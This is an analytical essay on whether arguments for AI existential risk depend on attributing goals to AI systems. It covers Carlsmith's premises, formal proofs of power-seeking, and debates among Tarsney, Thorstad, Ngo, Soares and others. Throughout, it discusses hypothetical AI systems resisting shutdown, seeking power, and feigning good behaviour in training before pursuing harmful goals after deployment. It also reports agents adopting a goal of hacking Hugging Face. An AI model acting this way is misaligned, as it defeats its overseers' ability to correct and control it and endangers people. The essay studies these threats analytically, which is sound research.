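# Defining agency without goals in arguments for AI risk

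## How arguments for AI risk use agency and goals

Many researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) expect companies to build systems that plan and act with little supervision, and think some of these systems could end up working against the people who built them. Something that acts in this sense is an agent, and its capacity to act is agency. The worst outcome these researchers discuss is an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction would be one example, and a future in which people had permanently lost control of their own affairs could be another.

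Most arguments for this danger involve goal attribution, which means saying that a system has a goal, either as a state inside the machine or as a useful description of what it does. Someone who thinks software cannot have goals may reject the conclusion without considering how capable the software is. Several writers have therefore tried to restate the danger with a weaker notion of agency, or with none. Whether they succeed depends on what role goals played in the original argument.

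### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) gave the argument in unusual detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Thorstad doubts parts of the case but treats this version as a leading one in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The argument centers on power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to affect many outcomes. Carlsmith holds that the following will be true by 2070. Italics mark where the argument relies on an objective, Carlsmith's usual word for a goal.

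1. Developers will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning: they make plans and carry them out, *in pursuit of objectives*, with the help of a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness: that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.
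2. Developers will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems of this kind that would never seek power in unintended ways, *because of problems with their objectives*, will be much harder to build than systems that would do so and yet look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will meet situations in which they seek power in unintended ways, *because of problems with their objectives*, and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
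5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true. He first put this at about 5 percent, then raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

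Objectives are used in two ways in the list. In premise 1, they help to define the class of systems that plan towards something. In premises 3 and 4, they are causes, because a fault in the objective is supposed to explain why a system seeks power. Premise 2 does not mention objectives but concerns the same class of systems as premise 1. Premises 5 and 6 depend least on objectives. If people lost control of their future through a process that involved no objectives, the loss could be just as permanent.

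Arguments for AI risk depend mostly on the causal part, as Carlsmith's definition of misaligned behaviour shows. Carlsmith counts behaviour as misaligned when it is unintended and results from a fault in the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price has failed, but its objective was fine. Carlsmith also imagines a program that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. Its objective is at fault and people may suffer, but humanity as a whole is in no danger. That would change if a capable system of this kind broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to correct it. Carlsmith remarks that nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but is not trying to avoid being cleaned up. The AI systems that people fear would try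 to avoid correction.

Instrumental convergence connects a faulty objective to power-seeking. It is the thesis that some means, such as resources and continued operation, serve almost any final goal, which is a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Without final goals the thesis has no content, because resources are no longer a means to anything.

In a footnote to his report, Carlsmith concedes that one can talk directly about AI systems that end up causing catastrophes, without mentioning agency or objectives. But one then needs a reason other than instrumental convergence to expect such systems, and Carlsmith thinks instrumental convergence is the strongest reason available. Yet he also lists "muddyness about abstractions" in this area among the most likely ways for the argument to mislead.

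Other versions of the argument depend on goals just as much. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, compresses it into four steps: capable systems arrive, some develop goals that conflict with human goals, some of those seek power to achieve their goals, and humanity loses control. This version replaces Carlsmith's "agentic planning" with "goal-directedness", the consistent pursuit of goals over long periods. Hadshar admits that nobody has yet defined this concept well. Carlsmith's later work adds more about goals to the argument. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* includes a category of "goal-content prerequisites". In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith judged that the earlier treatment of instrumental convergence had been too vague, and added conditions. The system must care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period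 for stolen power to be useful. Seeking power must also look better to it, on balance, than its best alternative. These conditions make the prediction more precise, but also give sceptics about machine goals more to object to.

### The standard view of agency

The sceptic's objection is easy to state using the standard philosophical view of agency, on which an agent is something that acts because of mental states such as beliefs and desires. For example, a traveller buys a plane ticket because she wants to be in New York and believes that the flight goes there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Agency* traces the modern form of this view to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. It separates the claim that agency is the capacity for intentional action from the further claim that an action is intentional when the right mental states cause it in the right way.

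If "agentic planning" means agency in this sense, premise 1 becomes a prediction that machines will have beliefs and desires. A reader who denies that they can will reject premise 1, and also premises 3 and 4, which are about the same machines' objectives. Carlsmith tried to avoid this by requiring only that a system's workings resemble planning closely enough for predictions based on planning to be correct. But words like "objectives" and "trying" encourage the stronger reading, which makes the argument depend on a dispute about machine minds that shows no sign of being resolved.

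Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. Because AI systems receive their "intentions" from outside, Rehak considers them tools and argues that calling them agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that use them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the opposing view, largely because it uses different definitions. It defines a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states, and finds good reasons to credit many AI systems with both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency that people ascribe to them. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine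 (2026) calls the denial that software can have goals an "old reflex" that is right about calculators and compilers but increasingly unhelpful for systems that carry out long projects.

More evidence about machines would settle only part of this question, because philosophers also disagree about when it is correct to ascribe a desire. The *Agency* entry explains that most defenders of the standard view are realists, who think the ascription is correct only if the system has internal states with the right content. Others follow Daniel Dennett's intentional stance and accept the ascription if it yields good predictions. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about how a program behaves and still disagree about whether it has desires.

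They could also agree about the harm. Rehak attributes the stock-market crashes that high-speed trading programs set off in 2012 to error and complex randomness, with no intention in the machines. The losses would be the same size even if the machines did have intentions.

A definition of agency can exclude machines even if it doesn't require mental states. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a "minimal agency" that even bacteria have, without mentally representing goals. But it requires an organism to maintain itself through its metabolism, which rules out every present AI system, including any that might be dangerous.

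### Three grades of goal-freedom

Writers who offer to do without goals may be giving up quite different things. It helps to distinguish three grades of goal-freedom.

A definition at the first grade leaves out goals as mental states but keeps the idea of a target. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency as observable behaviour that steers outcomes towards specific targets despite obstacles. A chess program has agency in this sense because it moves reliably towards its target, checkmate, whatever its opponent does and whether or not it "wants" to win.

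At the second grade, one can apply the definition without knowing which goal a system has. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents an agent's final goals by a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1. Tarsney then treats the function as if it were drawn at random, in a way that favours no outcome over any other and excludes no region of possible functions. One can then work out whether such an agent would be more likely than not to prefer, say, the option that leaves it with more power, without knowing its actual goal. The agent must still have a goal, however, and Tarsney introduces agents as systems with goals and beliefs. So a definition can reach the second grade while keeping everything that Rehak objects to.

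At the third grade, the definition contains no target outcome. One example is an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the system completes about half the time. Levine reports that on a set of software tasks this figure rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. Each task has a criterion of success, but the testers set it, so measuring what a system can do doesn't require attributing an aim to it.

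Many proposals that avoid talk of machine desires reach only the first grade. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that asking whether AI will hate people obscures the causal question. It replaces hatred with optimization, in which a system may select actions that improve its chances of completing a task, but which actions it selects still depends on its "objective". *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) counts a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals. This makes the mental states optional, but the description still uses goals.

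Carlsmith's own attempt at a restatement, in another footnote to the 2021 report, has the same limit. Suppose a system behaves in ways that promote a certain type of outcome across many complex circumstances. If this behaviour can be expected to carry over to a new circumstance, and gaining power there would promote the same type of outcome, then one should expect the system to seek power there. The restatement drops the word "objective" but still relies on a type of outcome, which somebody has to specify. It answers readers who object to attributing minds to machines, but not those who doubt that a large neural network steers towards any one outcome in particular.

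### Five systems and four tests

Any definition of agency sorts the world into cases, and five systems show quickly where a definition draws its lines.

The simplest example is a thermostat, which switches on a heater when the room is too cold. Carlsmith says that thermostats do not plan. Levine points out that a thermostat is easy to defeat, because if someone connects its output to an air conditioner, it will keep cooling the room it was meant to warm.

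Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games, as an agentic planner. But its model of the world covers only the board, so it has no strategic awareness.

It is harder to say whether a language model that answers one question and then stops is an agent. Carlsmith notes that a model may write an excellent business plan without choosing its words to promote any objective, and that the output alone may not show whether it chose them that way.

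The same kind of model becomes a coding agent that can work for days when it is put inside a program that lets it use tools. A person supplies an objective in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, and software carries out the plan and returns the results so that the model can revise the plan. Tarsney thinks that language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but that larger systems of this sort do behave like agents.

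The last case is a supply chain in which many firms have each handed their ordering, pricing and shipping to software, and no program oversees the whole. Such a chain could arise from the pressure Levine describes, where companies that refuse to delegate to technology they do not understand lose out to those that accept. People might lose control of the chain even if no program in it planned this.

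A notion that is to replace goals in Carlsmith's premises should pass four tests.

A definition of agency should separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. Many definitions that don't refer to a mind include too much. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a fire, which brings about one type of outcome fairly robustly and so satisfies many proposed definitions of agency. Fires are dangerous, but they don't anticipate and counter attempts to put them out. A definition can also include too little, if it excludes the supply chain because no single machine is in charge.

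An observer can apply a goal-free definition of agency without settling what the system wants. Levine describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the destination. A drone with a correct map and the goal of blocking the road might do exactly the same. Without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world, so a definition that depends on finding the system's true goal may be impossible for an outside observer to apply.

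Attributing goals to a system supports predictions about situations nobody has tried. The argument for AI risk needs such predictions because it concerns systems more capable than any that exist, in circumstances that no test has reproduced. A summary of past behaviour is not enough. For example, "it keeps the room warm" describes a thermostat accurately only until someone changes the wiring. The hard part of Carlsmith's restatement is the assumption that the system's behaviour will carry over to the new case, and any replacement for goals needs some support for that assumption.

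Rehak and someone who believes machines have desires could both accept a measured time horizon, because neither would have to change their view of machine minds. The measurement is narrow, though. A horizon of sixteen hours helps predict which software tasks a system can finish, but not what it will do when someone tries to switch it off.

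## The case for keeping goals in the argument

Knowing a system's goal can help predict whether it will resist shutdown. Tarsney repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to keep itself running, and we can predict this even if nobody has ever tried to switch it off. The prediction would be the same if its goal were to make paperclips.

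### Behaviour in situations nobody has tested

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, turned this reasoning into a small proof. They consider an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a value for each situation the agent could be in.

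Training does not determine which goal an agent acquires. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same rewards. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Suppose the agent reaches a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Training doesn't determine the values of these new situations, so they can be swapped without changing anything the agent did before. If a goal makes shutting down the best choice, we can swap the value of being off with the value of a situation the agent can keep returning to. The new goal fits the training just as well but favours staying on, because the agent can now collect the higher value repeatedly. If there are nine such situations, every goal that favours shutdown has nine counterparts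 that favour staying on, so at least nine in ten of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

The proof assumes a patient agent, a sharp break between training and the new situation, and a goal picked at random from those that fit its training. It also assumes that the agent has learned a goal, because the proof works by counting goals. Krakovna and Kramar list this first among their simplifying assumptions.

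### Tarsney's account of power

Tarsney wanted a more general result that did not depend on rewards of this kind. In this framework, the agent faces a decision tree that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes. Each path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice, and so determines the probability of each outcome. This set of probabilities is called a lottery. The agent picks the strategy whose lottery has the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

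Power is then the range of lotteries an agent can bring about from its current position. What the agent wants isn't part of this definition. Tarsney brings in goals to ask whether agents will choose power, using as a test case an agent whose utility function comes from the random draw described earlier. Tarsney adds the condition that the draw has no chance of producing an agent that values every outcome equally, because such an agent would in effect have no goals.

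Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Power is weakly convergent if the random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. The result depends on how one defines a "wider" range of lotteries, and Tarsney tries four definitions.

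| What makes one position more powerful than another | How likely the random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other does, and some more | More likely than not |
| It extends the other's lotteries in every direction | Probability 1 |
| It offers more lotteries after one relabels the outcomes | At least as likely as not |
| It extends the other's lotteries in every direction after one relabels the outcomes | More likely than not |

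The top row holds because an agent in the stronger position can still do whatever it would have done in the weaker one, so it never loses by moving there, and for some goals it gains. Survival roughly fits this pattern. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, whatever happens without it, and a surviving agent could get much the same lottery by doing nothing. Money and computing power come closer to the second row, because they improve the agent's chances with almost any goal. An agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to gain power of that kind. Relabelling reflects the fact that power does not depend on which outcomes an agent controls. For example, choosing between tea and coffee takes no more power than choosing between jam and honey.

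Most real choices satisfy none of these conditions, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney also proves that no better measure will solve the problem, because no ranking of all positions by power can ensure that the random agent always leans towards the higher-ranked one.

An example adapted from that proof shows why. Suppose a vacant plot will become a park, a school or a car park, and an agent has either a veto or a boost. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. Only the veto can reduce an outcome's probability to zero, and only the boost can raise one above 1/2, so neither range of lotteries contains the other, even if the outcomes are relabelled.

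Whether it is better to veto the car park or boost the park depends on the agent's goal. An agent that is easy to please might give the park and the school a utility of 1 and the car park 0. Vetoing the car park then gives an expected utility of 1, while boosting the park gives 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent that is hard to please might give the park 1 and everything else 0. The veto then gives 1/2 and the boost 3/5, so this agent chooses the boost.

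In general, if the best outcome has a utility of 1, the worst 0 and the middle one *m*, the veto is worth (1 + *m*)/2 and the boost (3 + *m*)/5, so the agent prefers the veto exactly when *m* is above 1/3. We cannot say which option an agent will probably take without knowing something about how its training shapes *m*.

The difficulty disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power already has every lottery available, so it could not gain more options by changing position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, and an agent with little influence might give up a lot to get it. Tarsney therefore expects the instrumental convergence thesis to be a better guide to AI systems that have a good chance of near-total power. It may be a poor guide to systems in a world like ours, where many parties hold power and seeking more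 of it is risky. The thesis is therefore more useful for understanding the last stage of a takeover than the steps leading to it.

One agent's power in this sense also doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents fight over power when they want different things and won't give way, which again depends on their goals.

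### From useful to catastrophic

An agent might not pursue power even when power would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for AI risk depends on agents that want power so much that they will accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that states seek power without necessarily destroying their competitors.

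Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also studied agents with randomly selected desires, and found only biases, such as a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and a bias towards keeping their current desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping desires, on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so has not failed to pursue any goal of its own.

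Thorstad also doubts that counting possible goals reveals much about actual agents. In an earlier proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues, most ways of rearranging an agent's values make it avoid shutdown, partly because being off is a single state with no further options. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The same counting now implies that most agents will enter it. If they would, adding a Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland is not much different from being off, the number of states was always a poor guide to what agents will do. The same doubt applies to Krakovna and Kramar's proof, which also treats every goal that fits the training as equally likely.

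Thorstad's evidence about real systems is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise an objectionable plan, but it doesn't show how a far more capable system would act if it had the means to carry one out.

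The objections weaken the claim that one can predict catastrophe without knowing an agent's goals. Thorstad expects less harm because agents may value other things more than power, and he concludes that the argument needs more substantial assumptions about what AI systems are like and what motivates them. A reader persuaded by him therefore has more reason to ask about a system's goals.

### Goal-directedness as the dangerous ingredient

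Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose preventing the danger by building AI systems without goals. They think a system could escape human control only if it combined intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to it). Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be highly intelligent and still have no affordances.

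On this definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. Such a preference is arbitrary in that the system could just as well have had the opposite one. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but someone could build one that prefers to lose. A classifier that sorts images into cats and dogs has no such preference if its training only rewards it for fitting its probabilities to the data. It acquires one if the engineers artificially give cats twice as much weight as dogs.

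A language model may or may not be goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues do not count a model as goal-directed if it has only learned to predict human text. Developers usually make it goal-directed afterwards by training it to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. A user can also write a goal into the prompt of a model without this training, which will then continue the text as a person with that goal might.

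Intelligence and affordances determine what a system can do, but not what it will use them for. A preference gives it a reason to use them, and to preserve itself if continued operation would help bring about the preferred outcome. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose a "Scientist AI" that keeps the intelligence but has no goals and very few affordances. It would develop theories to explain its data and estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct.

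If they are right, an argument that leaves out goals cannot explain why such a system would be safer than an equally intelligent agent. But their definition is broad enough to include the classifier that favours cats, which is no threat to anyone, so goal-directedness alone does not separate dangerous systems from harmless ones.

They also admit that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and carrying out the answers. The model itself would not change, and the goal would belong to the larger system around it. Levine makes a similar point about a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb. In both cases the goal matters, but inspecting the model or the drone alone might not reveal it.

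### Ngo's cognitive definition

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks that we have to look at how a system makes its decisions, because definitions based only on behaviour give too little basis for predicting what it will do. Almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so calling a system a utility maximiser rules out very little. The intentional stance works well for people and familiar machines because observers already know roughly what goals to expect, but they have no such knowledge of a neural network with a trillion parameters. A system may also pursue a goal badly, in which case its actions are a poor guide to that goal.

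Ngo instead defines goal-directedness by a set of cognitive abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. A goal-directed system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. It considers many possible plans, including long ones, and chooses among them by the value of their outcomes. Its choices take account of effects that are distant in space and time. Its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best, and it revises that plan when circumstances change.

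These abilities help explain why some goals lead to power-seeking and others don't. A system that considers only its next step, or cares only about small, local effects, has little use for lasting power. Ngo doesn't think intelligence automatically brings all these abilities. Even a highly agentic system might never seek power if its goal were to remain subordinate to humans.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo co-authored, gives a practical reason to examine a system's internal goals as well as its behaviour. During training, a system with harmful goals could behave identically to one with harmless goals if it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned for behaving well would reinforce its harmful goals, and the system might seek power openly only after deployment.

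*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise treats good behaviour as weaker evidence of good goals in more capable systems. But it describes the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal. A cognitive definition makes the possibility of scheming precise enough to investigate, but researchers still have to find the relevant planning inside the system.

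### Whether the goals belong to the system

A sceptic may reply that the only goals involved are the developers'. Engineers choose the training objective, the quantity that training is supposed to increase, and the system merely ends up doing well at it. Ngo accepts this distinction between the training objective and the system's own goals. Evolution gave insects instincts that sustain complex societies, but an insect doesn't need to understand or want them. Similarly, a program could become very good at making money on the stock market without having any goal that involves money.

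This objection rules out inferring a system's goals from its training objective, but it doesn't show that the system has none. Training rewarded the CoinRun agent for reaching the coin, but in the new levels it went to the end of the level. "It is trying to reach the end" describes its behaviour there better than the training objective does, but so does "it has a habit of running through the level", and the experiment alone can't show which is right. Blocking the usual route would test this, because an agent with a goal would look for another route.

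A system's goal does not have to come from a person, either. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and that the goal came from another AI agent. Knowing this goal would have helped people predict what the agents would do next. Rehak could still say that each agent received its intention from outside, but knowing that would not have helped with the prediction.

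In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List credits many AI systems with beliefs and desires and defends a realist view of these states. He argues that successfully explaining a system from the intentional stance is evidence of something real in it, just as the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Consciousness is a separate matter, because a system could have goals and make choices without experiencing anything.

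One objection is that a language model only produces text that statistically fits its prompt. List answers that training to predict text could still create internal states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened. Another objection is that an AI system is just an algorithm, and talk of its goals is at best convenient. List replies that a person is also a collection of cells, yet it can still be true that she voted for a party because she preferred it.

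The evidence about space and time supports beliefs more directly than desires, and the case for desires depends more on what they explain. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a language agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and act, which organised a Valentine's Day party in a simulated world. The agent had many conversations over a day, and without the goal of holding a party, little would connect them or explain why the party happened.

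List applies this reasoning only to some of the machines that one could describe as having goals. We can adequately explain a thermostat or a chess computer without mentioning choices, so he thinks that treating either as choosing anything would over-interpret it. His case for more complex systems therefore depends on the lack of a good alternative explanation. If researchers found an equally simple and accurate account of a language agent that didn't mention goals, List would have much less reason to say that it has any.

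## Agency as behaviour that steers around obstacles

List's case for machine desires rests on how well goals explain what a system does. Other writers set aside what is inside the system and use "want" to describe its behaviour. In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) calls steering around obstacles wanting in the behaviourist sense, and illustrates it with a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals, even if they knew nothing about its mechanism.

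### From long tasks to resisting shutdown

Soares was answering people who thought language models had weakened the argument for AI risk because the models were capable but didn't seem to want anything. In 2023 the models were also poor at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects. Soares claims that the models' apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks are more or less the same fact.

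1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that wanders off towards something else at each obstacle will rarely finish. To succeed reliably, it has to get past the obstacle and return to the same target.
3. Returning to the same target despite obstacles is wanting in the behaviourist sense, so systems that get better at long tasks will also come to want things more.
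4. Someone who tries to shut the system down is one more obstacle, and a system that is good at getting past obstacles may get past this one too.

The first step matters because a system that could plan everything in advance would never need to adjust. In a comment that a reader quoted in the online discussion of the post, Soares argues that the world is too large and chaotic for such plans. If each experiment in a research project can turn out in three ways, a plan that covers every possible run of ten experiments needs 3^10 = 59,049 branches, and on many of them the right response would be to rethink the whole approach. Waiting for the results and deciding then takes much less work.

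*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) gives some support to the link between long tasks and coping with obstacles. It compares AI agents' scores on simple exercises, meant to isolate skills such as persistence and adaptability, with their results on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. Scores on one adaptability exercise, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with the SWE-bench results. But some models are better than others at most things, which could produce a high correlation even if adaptability contributed little to the repairs.

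Soares admits that the connection between long tasks and wanting seems almost tautological to him. A system that reliably reaches a target despite surprises keeps reaching it by definition. The fourth step, however, predicts how a system will respond to a new kind of obstacle, so it is not true by definition.

One commenter in the discussion uses chess to challenge that step. A chess program makes excellent long-term plans, but it does nothing to stop someone who turns over the board or swaps the pieces mid-game. Either a system can make such plans without wanting anything, or the program counts as wanting to win and knowing that a system wants something does little to help us predict how it will behave in the real world.

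Soares had already called chess a limited case of wanting, because the program wins however its opponent moves. The commenter's example shows how much the range of obstacles matters. The program can handle any legal move, but it can't handle interference from outside the game. Soares's fourth step requires systems to learn from long tasks a skill broad enough to handle interference by people, and the definition of wanting doesn't guarantee that systems will learn it.

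Soares makes a separate claim about which target a system will have, and says he offers even less argument for it. Early humans pursued things like good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which helped them pass on their genes. An alien watching them might have concluded that they wanted as many descendants as possible, but the later invention of birth control showed that they had been pursuing a messier set of goals. Soares expects that an AI system will similarly pursue a mix of things that correlated with success in training, and that this mix will very probably differ from what the programmers intended. A system could then be very good at getting past obstacles while pursuing an unintended target.

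### Whether the model or the whole system wants

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that long tasks require wanting in any sense that matters for AI risk. In the discussion of the post, he considers a system that gives good answers when someone asks how to get as much X as possible. The system may not want X at all. It might answer equally well about Y, because it has a general skill at working out which actions lead to which results. Another commenter adds that someone could complete a long task by asking such a system again after every obstacle, even if it never wanted the outcome.

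Defenders of Soares answer that something in this arrangement does want X. The model alone may have no fixed target, but it keeps returning to one when it runs with its scaffold, the program that prompts it and carries out its answers. One defender says that wanting comes in degrees, and that suitable prompts and a scaffold increase the degree to which a language model wants things.

Christiano replies that anyone may define "want" this way, but that the definition then does not support the prediction about shutdown. If an agent wants whatever its prompt tells it to pursue, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments for AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. He therefore objects that the argument switches between two meanings of the word. Completing a long task shows that a system wants something in a weak sense, but only a stronger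 sense of wanting implies that it would undermine safety measures.

A defender of this definition would rather leave human control out of it. They would first establish that systems able to do long tasks want things, and then ask whether people can see and change what those systems want. This division is reasonable, but accepting it means conceding that most of the danger depends on the second question, because an agent might get past every bug and missing file on the way to X and still stop as soon as someone prompts it to.

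A system's training could determine which kind of wanting it has. Another commenter imagines an AI system that spends six months on a project while a person rates its actions an hour at a time. This training might teach the system to do whatever will look good to the rater, without caring how the project ends. The overall arrangement would still pursue the project, much as a company can follow a ten-year plan with employees who mainly want to please their managers. The commenter thinks the danger depends on how far ahead the system's own wants extend. He adds that the reassurance would weaken if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, because people would then understand less about why it kept returning to its target.

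Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, accepted Soares's main point in a later review of the post. People worried about AI risk are relieved that language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals by themselves. The same fact disappoints investors who hope for an AI that can found and run a company, and if they succeed in building one, they will make the risk worse. Even so, Byrnes voted strongly against including the post in a collection of the best of 2023, because he found it obvious and thought it ignored the real reasons for hope.

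He gives three such reasons. A system might want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and integrity might win when the two conflict. Its wants might work in a way that doesn't make turning against people attractive in new situations. Or developers might keep people involved in the decisions and never build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. The first possibility is compatible with Soares's definition, because an agent that always stops when its operator says so brings about its own stopping as reliably as anything else it does.

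A critic in the discussion asked Soares for predictions that would separate his theory from others, and offered some in return. The critic gave a 70 percent chance that by December 1, 2025, AI systems would write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a novel picked at random from a typical American bookstore, and, if so, an 85 percent chance that a system as "tool-like" as the language model GPT-4 could do it. Together, these imply about a 60 percent chance that AI would master novel-writing, a long task Soares had mentioned, without acquiring general goal-directedness. A commenter whose view was closer to Soares's predicted that no AI system would trade reliably on its own behalf before it clearly wanted things.

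The critic didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept, and someone replied that this was almost the whole disagreement. Even many successful AI novels would therefore not have settled the main question.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's intentional stance suggests a test, because it ties talk of goals to successful prediction. We can predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of, which Dennett calls the physical stance. Or we can take the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Both may be possible for the same object, but one is often much easier.

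*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses Dennett's examples of a falling stone and a thermostat. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. The thermostat is a borderline case because it can be described by a rule, "if the temperature is too low, start heating", or by a goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting". The two descriptions are about equally simple and predict about equally well.

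The third example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Orseau and colleagues consider a version that uses only its neural network and reacts to the current position without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers with no obvious pattern, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its play well. The intentional stance can therefore be useful for a system that does not consider any plans, even though Ngo's cognitive definition requires a goal-directed system to consider them.

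### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system an agent when describing it by the goal it pursues, and a device when describing it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. Every system fits both kinds of description to some extent. An observer works out how probable each kind of description made the system's behaviour, then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

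Suppose the observer starts out undecided, giving "agent" and "device" a probability of 1/2 each. The goal descriptions gave the observed behaviour a probability of 0.2 and the mechanical descriptions gave it 0.02. The probability that the system is an agent is then

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1 / 0.11 ≈ 0.91.

A more sceptical observer, who initially gave "agent" a probability of 0.1, would end up at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.018) ≈ 0.53 after seeing the same behaviour. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's starting probability, and call it a subjective probability.

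They tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the goal descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with some mistakes. In the mechanical descriptions, its next move depended only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. The table gives the results for four of its journeys.

| What the triangle did | Which description predicted it better | By what factor |
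|---|---|---|
| Went in circles for 25 steps | Mechanism | More than 200 million |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Goal | About 940 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Goal | Nearly 100,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Mechanism | About 12 |

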